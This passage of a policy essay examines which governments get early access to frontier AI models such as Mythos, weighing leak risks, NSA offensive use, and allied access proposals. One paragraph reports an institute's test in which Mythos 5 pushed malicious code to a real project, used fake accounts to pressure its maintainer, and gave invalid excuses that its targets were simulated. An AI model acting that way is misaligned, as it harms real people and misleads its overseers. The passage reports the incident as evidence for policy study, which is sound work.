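Britain's skill, alliance and laws did not change between June and September 2026, yet it did not get early access to Mythos 5.1, so the White House request explains the lack of access better than any of those factors. Ticong reported that Anthropic had also paused some outside cyber tests, but that would not explain why the institute's other work, such as checking whether people can monitor the model's reasoning, was also missing.

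### Leicht's argument that access will become scarce

Leicht argued in May 2026 that the Mythos launch was an early case of a lasting trend. In his view, security, computing costs and the US government's involvement will each restrict access to the best models, and each will make the others worse.

Developers limit access partly for security, to prevent misuse. A developer gives a dangerous model to defenders first, then to vetted customers, and to everyone only when it is no longer the best available. Developers also worry about distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. Leicht estimates that companies that do this are six to nine months behind the leaders. If a competitor can copy a model that quickly, the developer has only those months to recover the cost of building it, which gives it a commercial reason to check customers more strictly.

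Second, Leicht argues that AI does not spread like ordinary software. Once Microsoft has written a program, another copy costs it almost nothing. A frontier model needs scarce chips for every answer, so a new customer may displace an existing one. Prices for a given level of ability fall quickly, but Leicht thinks this doesn't help countries that need the best model, because each new generation costs more to run than the last. A foreign government seeking access therefore has less bargaining power than a large software buyer once had.

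Once American officials control access for security reasons, they may use that control for other purposes. Leicht notes that the Trump administration often links separate issues in negotiations, for example by threatening to withhold intelligence in a trade dispute. He also suggests that the National Security Agency would want to see which of its secret exploits a new model can find before anyone patches them.

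He expected new models to go first to the US security agencies, then to trusted American companies and perhaps a few foreign ones, and later to other vetted firms. Most people would get limited products. The June executive order, signed within weeks, set out much the same sequence for the first steps, and the release of Mythos 5.1 followed it closely.

The rest of the forecast has been less accurate so far. The public got GPT-5.6 Sol 13 days after its limited release, and paying users were due to get GPT-6 Astra within days. Leicht's argument about computing costs explains why access is scarce, but not who gets it. A shortage would push developers towards the customers who pay most, some of whom are foreign. Only his third point, the US government's involvement, predicts that a government's nationality determines how early it gets access.

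Leicht proposes that allies offer American companies cheap energy for data centres in return for guaranteed access to frontier models. The companies would then have a financial reason to lobby against any attempt by Washington to block that access. The plan works only if their lobbying succeeds, which is uncertain, since Anthropic needed 18 days and new promises to end the June controls.

### Motives that the record cannot separate

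Fear of Washington or caution about the AI Act could explain Anthropic's delay in giving the EU access before June. Either motive would have led the company to hold meetings and postpone an offer. Its correspondence with the Commission and the White House would show which came first, but nobody has published it.

It is also hard to tell whether developers are acting on security concerns or political pressure, because officials cite security when they intervene. A developer that limits a model to American organisations may share that concern or may only be obeying. If Washington publicly cleared a foreign agency and the developer still refused it access, that would suggest the developer was not just obeying.

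It is hard to tell whether Britain gets early access because of its skilled testers or its close alliance with the United States, because there is no government with equally skilled testers but no such alliance to compare it with. It would be easier to test in Europe whether developers withhold models because they fear regulators. If Anthropic gave its next restricted model to ENISA but not to the AI Office, even though the Office had offered the same security, the more likely explanation would be that Anthropic was reluctant to hand evidence to a regulator.

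## Arguments for and against favouring the home government

Giving the home government priority can mean that the US government gets a model a few days before its allies, or that it uses the model for months while they have no access. Most arguments for priority support a short head start much better than a long one. The principle also has to apply to other countries, so if the US government may see OpenAI's models first because OpenAI is American, the Chinese government may see DeepSeek's first. Someone who accepts only the American claim is arguing for American advantage, which gives other countries no reason to agree.

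### Authority, defence and secrets

A warning is most useful to someone who can act on it, and the home government can, so there is a good reason to tell it early what testers find. UK AISI can only warn a developer that a model is dangerous, while the US Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models in an evening.

However, the home government's authority over foreigners who use a model on American servers is still legally unsettled, according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*. Blocking a release is also only one way to act on a finding. Any government can patch its own systems and warn its banks, even if it has no power over the developer.

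Supporters of home priority emphasise defence most. The America First Policy Institute wants the US government to have early access so that it can harden American networks, citing a "sacred responsibility" to put Americans' security first. The need seems real. In June a US official confirmed that a Mythos model had found vulnerabilities in classified government systems, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). Senator Mark Warner had told a hearing that, according to the head of the National Security Agency (NSA), the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. The agency declined to comment. If Warner was right, making the NSA wait for access would have been reckless.

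But other governments presumably have similar weaknesses, so this argument supports giving early access to every government with sensitive networks. To justify putting one first, supporters must add that a government is entitled to care more about its own citizens than about foreigners, which most people accept. That explains why the US government wants to be first, but a company with customers in Canada and Japan has reason to care about their security too.

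The home government may also hold secrets that testers need. This argument is strong when the tests concern nuclear weapons, because only people with clearance can judge some of a model's answers, but it is weaker in other fields. Uren (2026), in *The AI Regulation Knife Fight*, credits US intelligence agencies with deep expertise in cybersecurity but points out that chemical and biological weapons are not the NSA's speciality. Uren therefore wants the agencies involved in assessing models but not in sole charge. Britain and France also have nuclear weapons and secrets of their own. A developer can let several governments use a model at once, so the others need not wait while one runs a secret test.

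### The risk of leaks

Each new recipient is another place from which a model could leak. Suppose, for illustration, that each recipient leaks the model with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that none of the n recipients leaks the model is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The table uses p = 2%.

| Recipients | Chance of at least one leak | Increase from adding one more |
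|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2.0 points |
| 2 | 4% | 1.9 points |
| 10 | 18% | 1.6 points |
| 30 | 45% | 1.1 points |
| 200 | 98% | 0.04 points |

Going from two recipients to thirty raises the risk of a leak from about 4% to about 45%, which is a good reason not to expand a short list. But when the list is already long, one more recipient adds little risk. On these assumptions, a developer that has already accepted about 200 organisations, as Anthropic did in June, cannot justify refusing one well-protected government agency by citing the risk of leaks.

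Real recipients also differ in how well they protect a model. If 29 careful organisations each have a 0.5% chance of leaking it and one careless organisation has a 20% chance, the chance of at least one leak is about 31%. Removing the careless organisation reduces this to about 14%, while removing ten careful ones reduces it only to about 27%. Checking each recipient's security therefore reduces risk more than limiting the number of recipients.

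Nationality is a poor substitute for such checks. People who worry about sharing with allies often think of Klaus Fuchs, a British citizen who gave the Soviet Union secrets from the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. But Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that several Americans, including the Rosenbergs, also spied for the Soviet Union.

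Leaks may also have a shared cause. If all recipients use the model through the developer's servers, one flaw in those servers could expose it. In the extreme case where such a flaw is the only possible cause of a leak, and has a 2% chance of causing one, the risk is 2% whether there is one recipient or thirty.

The formula also counts every leak as equally bad, but leaked weights are worse than a leaked password. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, explain that a developer hosting a model can monitor its use, update its safeguards and cut people off, but loses that control once someone else has a copy of the weights. They cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from an open model for less than $200. An intruder with a stolen password may have hours before the developer notices, whereas someone with stolen weights can keep using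 them even after the theft is discovered. An agency that wants to scan its own code can use the hosted model and doesn't need the weights.

Finally, the calculation leaves out the harm that earlier defence prevents. If a leak would do 100 units of harm, and adding a third recipient raises the chance of a leak by 1.9 percentage points, then sharing adds 1.9 units of expected harm. It is worthwhile if that recipient prevents more than 1.9 units. Some recipients could prevent a lot. Uren wrote that Mozilla had reportedly fixed about 270 flaws in Firefox with the help of Mythos Preview and other models. Those fixes protect people who never had access to the models.

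### Harm abroad and bias at home

If attackers use an American model to shut down a hospital in Lyon, Americans suffer little of the harm. A government that thinks mainly of its own citizens may therefore accept too much risk to everyone else. Patches for software used both at home and abroad reduce this problem, but they don't protect systems that exist only abroad.

In *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*, Melissa Hathaway, a former White House cybersecurity adviser, argues that governments, software vendors, infrastructure operators and emergency teams should coordinate internationally to disclose and repair flaws, according to the abstract in Schneier (2026). Foreign emergency teams would then need early warning of flaws, but not necessarily access to the model that found them.

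A home government may also be tempted to play down risks. Leicht argues in *Locked Down* that the US government depends on its AI companies for its strategic lead and for a rising stock market, so bad news about their models is unwelcome. According to Uren, CAISI took down a web page in May announcing its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI because of what the Washington Post described as White House "sensitivity". The page did not announce test results, so its removal is not evidence that anyone hid a danger, but it does suggest that CAISI has limited control over what it publishes.

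Governments can exaggerate risks too. More than 100 security experts told the administration in June that the Mythos models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, the Associated Press reported. A second government's test would help outsiders judge both kinds of error.

A second tester adds more when its methods differ from the first tester's. Suppose two teams each miss a certain fault 30% of the time. If their misses are independent, both miss it only 9% of the time. If they use the same methods, they may both miss it almost 30% of the time.

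UK AISI's work on Mythos 5 shows what another tester can contribute. During its July tests, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, according to the AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). The institute then recreated the situation in simulations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reports that Mythos 5 often attacked even when it said, in answer to a direct question, that doing so would harm real people. It also gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated. Other developers' models behaved similarly, so the finding is useful beyond one company or country.

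The same incident is also an argument against adding testers carelessly, because the attack happened during a test. It caused no real harm, but a less skilled institute might have noticed it later. Accidents are thus a risk in addition to leaks, and requiring secure test environments would reduce the risk of accidents without leaving all the testing to one government.

Long delays can also hurt the home government. In *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, Kerry (2026) argues that the June order undermined the administration's plan to export American AI, because other countries were already frustrated with American technology and wanted their own. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War to Itself* recommends that officials and developers decide on restrictions transparently and consistently, and give allies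 faster access. A short head start with a known end date would avoid most of this damage.

### Flaws that an agency may want to keep

An intelligence agency that gets a model first can exploit the flaws it finds instead of reporting them. According to TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*, the NSA reportedly used Mythos on its own systems, then on Microsoft's, and then began exploring its use in offensive operations, though it is unclear whether the agency has used it in live ones. Semafor's *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking* describes the agency as already using the model offensively, but TechRepublic's more cautious account is safer to rely on.

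Officials did not disclose which flaws the model found in Microsoft's products or whether the NSA already knew about them, according to eWeek's *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws*. The published evidence therefore does not show that the NSA kept any particular flaw secret, although it does show the agency's interest in offensive cyber operations.

Getting a model first would make it easier for the NSA to keep software flaws secret and exploit them. The agency could find new flaws before the software's maker does, and it could use its existing exploits before patches arrive, as Leicht fears. Microsoft and other companies were searching their own code with Mythos Preview while the NSA was using it, so they could find and fix a flaw that the agency preferred to keep. Under the June executive order, the government can have a model for up to 30 days before any trusted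 partner can search with it.

The NSA also has a reason to report flaws, because hiding one leaves American networks exposed. Giving the model to more governments wouldn't remove the temptation to hide flaws, since Canada's and Australia's cyber agencies also belong to signals intelligence services. But it would make hiding a flaw less rewarding, because an agency that knows several others are searching the same software with the same model has to assume they will find the same flaws.

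Another possible safeguard is to require an agency to report any flaw it finds during its exclusive period to the software's maker before that period ends. Outsiders would struggle to check whether the agency had complied.

### McBride's argument about governance from abroad

According to The Next Web, Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute expects Britain to lose access because the US government increasingly treats the American lead in AI as a security asset. Britain leads a network of institutes that depend on early access to American models. The US government could see those institutes as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

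US Senator Ted Cruz had already made a similar complaint in November 2024. He objected that the Biden administration had signed a testing agreement with Britain without giving it to Congress, and that the British institute was opening an office in San Francisco. He asked the Justice Department to investigate whether the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit that works with the institute, should have registered as a foreign agent, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024). Cruz believed that Europeans were bringing burdensome regulation into the United States.

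Suspicion of foreign influence continues, though its targets vary. *Gooden Calls for DOJ Probe into Foreign Influence of U.S. AI Policy*, from the office of Congressman Lance Gooden, describes a later request for an investigation into adversaries' propaganda and hidden funding. Those activities are very different from an allied institute testing a model at the developer's invitation.

The obvious reply to McBride is that a voluntary test gives Britain no power to block a release. A developer can refuse the test, ignore the results or launch before the testers finish, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. If Britain's access is a form of patronage that depends on the goodwill of American companies and perhaps the US government, as Dacombe (2026) says in *Britain can’t ban its way to AI power*, then Britain is the one under foreign influence.

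A tester can still influence a developer without having a veto. Anthropic restructured its safeguards after government testers found a weakness, and a damaging public report could put off customers. Voluntary tests might also lead to binding rules. In October the British government was preparing to call for international regulation of AI, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). McBride's argument applies better to the EU, whose AI Office can restrict or recall a model, though only on the European market.

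The White House's request in September makes McBride's account of American thinking more plausible, but does not show that the thinking is right. Countries routinely check foreign products that their citizens will use. If officials in Washington worry that letting Britain test a model will give it a veto, they can agree with Britain in advance that it won't.

### Arming foreign states and serving one's own

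A company that gives a foreign intelligence agency a model able to break into networks may be arming a foreign state. The same concern leads governments to license weapons exports, and it supports giving the home government some say over the most powerful forms of access. It applies much less to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which defends networks rather than attacking them. Terms that restrict a model to defensive use are helpful, but a developer may not be able to tell whether an agency patched a flaw or kept it to use in an attack.

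Other governments fear that developers will become instruments of the American state. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes a clause from NSPM-11, an American national security memorandum. The clause requires that no company be able to disable an AI system on which American personnel depend for their missions, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This would protect the military from a supplier switching off its equipment during an operation, but it would also deprive a developer of its most effective way to object to how the military uses its model.

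Uren (2026) argues in *America's Next Top (Cyber) Model* that the NSA and US Cyber Command need models from every American developer, because nobody knows which company will lead next. This is sensible advice for the US government, but a foreign ministry deciding whether to let an American model search its code may look for a supplier with fewer ties to US intelligence.

The home government can gain control without giving orders. Leicht argues that once the NSA sees models first, it can delay a release by dragging out its tests or returning calls on Monday instead of Friday. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, objected that giving the NSA and the Office of the National Cyber Director first access would create a bottleneck open to political capture. RUSI adds that companies without a shared standard have to negotiate alone, and that a company the Pentagon has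 labelled a supply-chain risk has little power to refuse.

Giving Washington a veto over foreign access would reduce the danger of arming foreign states but make developers more dependent on their own government. Leicht would address this by dividing authority among civilian agencies, Congress and outside evaluators, so that intelligence officials are not the only people who understand a model. This would protect Americans from an overbearing agency, but allies would benefit only indirectly because none of those bodies represents them.

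### What the proposed remedies would change

The table compares five proposals by their effect on access and by whether the US government could still cut a foreign government off.

| Proposal | What would change | Could Washington still cut off access? |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory testing | A government could punish a developer for refusing a test | Yes, with an export order |
| Joint testing by allies | Several institutes would test a model together | Yes, by withdrawing or telling developers to wait |
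| Access in return for hosting data centres | A developer would lose money by breaking its promise | Yes, but American companies would bear some of the cost |
| Allied partnership to develop models | Allies would help pay for a model and have agreed rights to use it | Yes, if the United States leads the project |
| International body | Countries would share standards and inspections | Yes, unless the United States accepted binding access rules |

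Belfield describes how mandatory testing could develop. Developers would first share their own test results, then let independent institutes test their models, and eventually need a regulator's permission to release the riskiest ones. A regulator with doubts could demand more tests or stronger safeguards. The main objection is that such a law works only where the developer is based or wants to sell, and a foreign law cannot override an American export order. If only the United States passed a testing law, its government would have even more control than it has now.

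Allies could also test models jointly, as Britain and the United States already do in some cases. UK AISI and CAISI together tested the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, and found it well behind the newest frontier models, according to Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions*. Joint tests should also ease the worry about governance from abroad, since American officials would take part. Belfield suggests that institutes could specialise, with one studying biological risks, for example, and another studying how models work internally. Developers would then spend less time answering the same questions. The main objection is that joint testing of closed American models still depends on American consent. Testers who share methods may also make the same mistakes.

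**Access in return for hosting data centres.** Leicht proposes that host countries trade cheap power for guaranteed access. If a company broke its promise, the host could cut the power, leaving the company with an expensive building it could not use. The main objection is that the company would still have to obey an export order. Cutting the power would also hurt the host, which would lose computing capacity and future investors. Model weights may also be easier to steal from data centres abroad, and few poor countries have cheap power to offer.

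Belfield compares an allied AI partnership to the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with allies. Each partner's contribution influenced how much technology it received and its place in the queue for aircraft. An AI partnership would pool money, chips, energy and researchers to train frontier models in American data centres under American security. Allies could use the models through a central service, or license approved bodies at home to run them.

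Belfield ranks the allied project against a private project and a purely national one on seven criteria. It comes first on five, including safety and legitimacy, second to the national project on security, and last on feasibility. These rankings are judgements, but the low one for feasibility is hard to dispute. The project could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and American companies are already building frontier models without it. Belfield also expects Washington to make the final decisions and keep the best access. Allies would therefore still have lower priority, but a contract would set out what they were owed.

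Belfield proposes an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sets nuclear safeguards, inspects facilities and promotes peaceful uses. Critics of the comparison say that countries disagree about AI's dangers, that software is harder to inspect than uranium, and that the nuclear agency has failed. Belfield replies that testing will produce evidence about the dangers, that training a frontier model requires enormous and visible data centres, and that the nuclear agency is a success by most assessments.

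The reply about data centres holds for training, but inspectors who knew where a company had trained a model still could not make it share the model with Kenya. The main objection is political. The Trump administration prefers deals with individual countries, and its rivalry with China makes a common agreement harder, according to Chatham House. Belfield accepts that building such institutions may take decades, while new Mythos models have appeared every few months.

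Published rules for choosing trusted partners would be quicker. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* describes a proposal to add such rules, and independent assessment, to the June executive order. RUSI objects that "trusted partner" is a political label used in place of a technical one. It recommends matching each level of access to specific security controls, giving recipients no more access than their task requires, and setting an end date. It also asks whether a review needs the full 30 days.

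The main objection is that standards take years to write, so RUSI would start with a common vocabulary and a public explanation of what triggers a review and how a partner qualifies. A foreign agency could then prepare before applying, and officials who refused a qualified ally would have to explain why.
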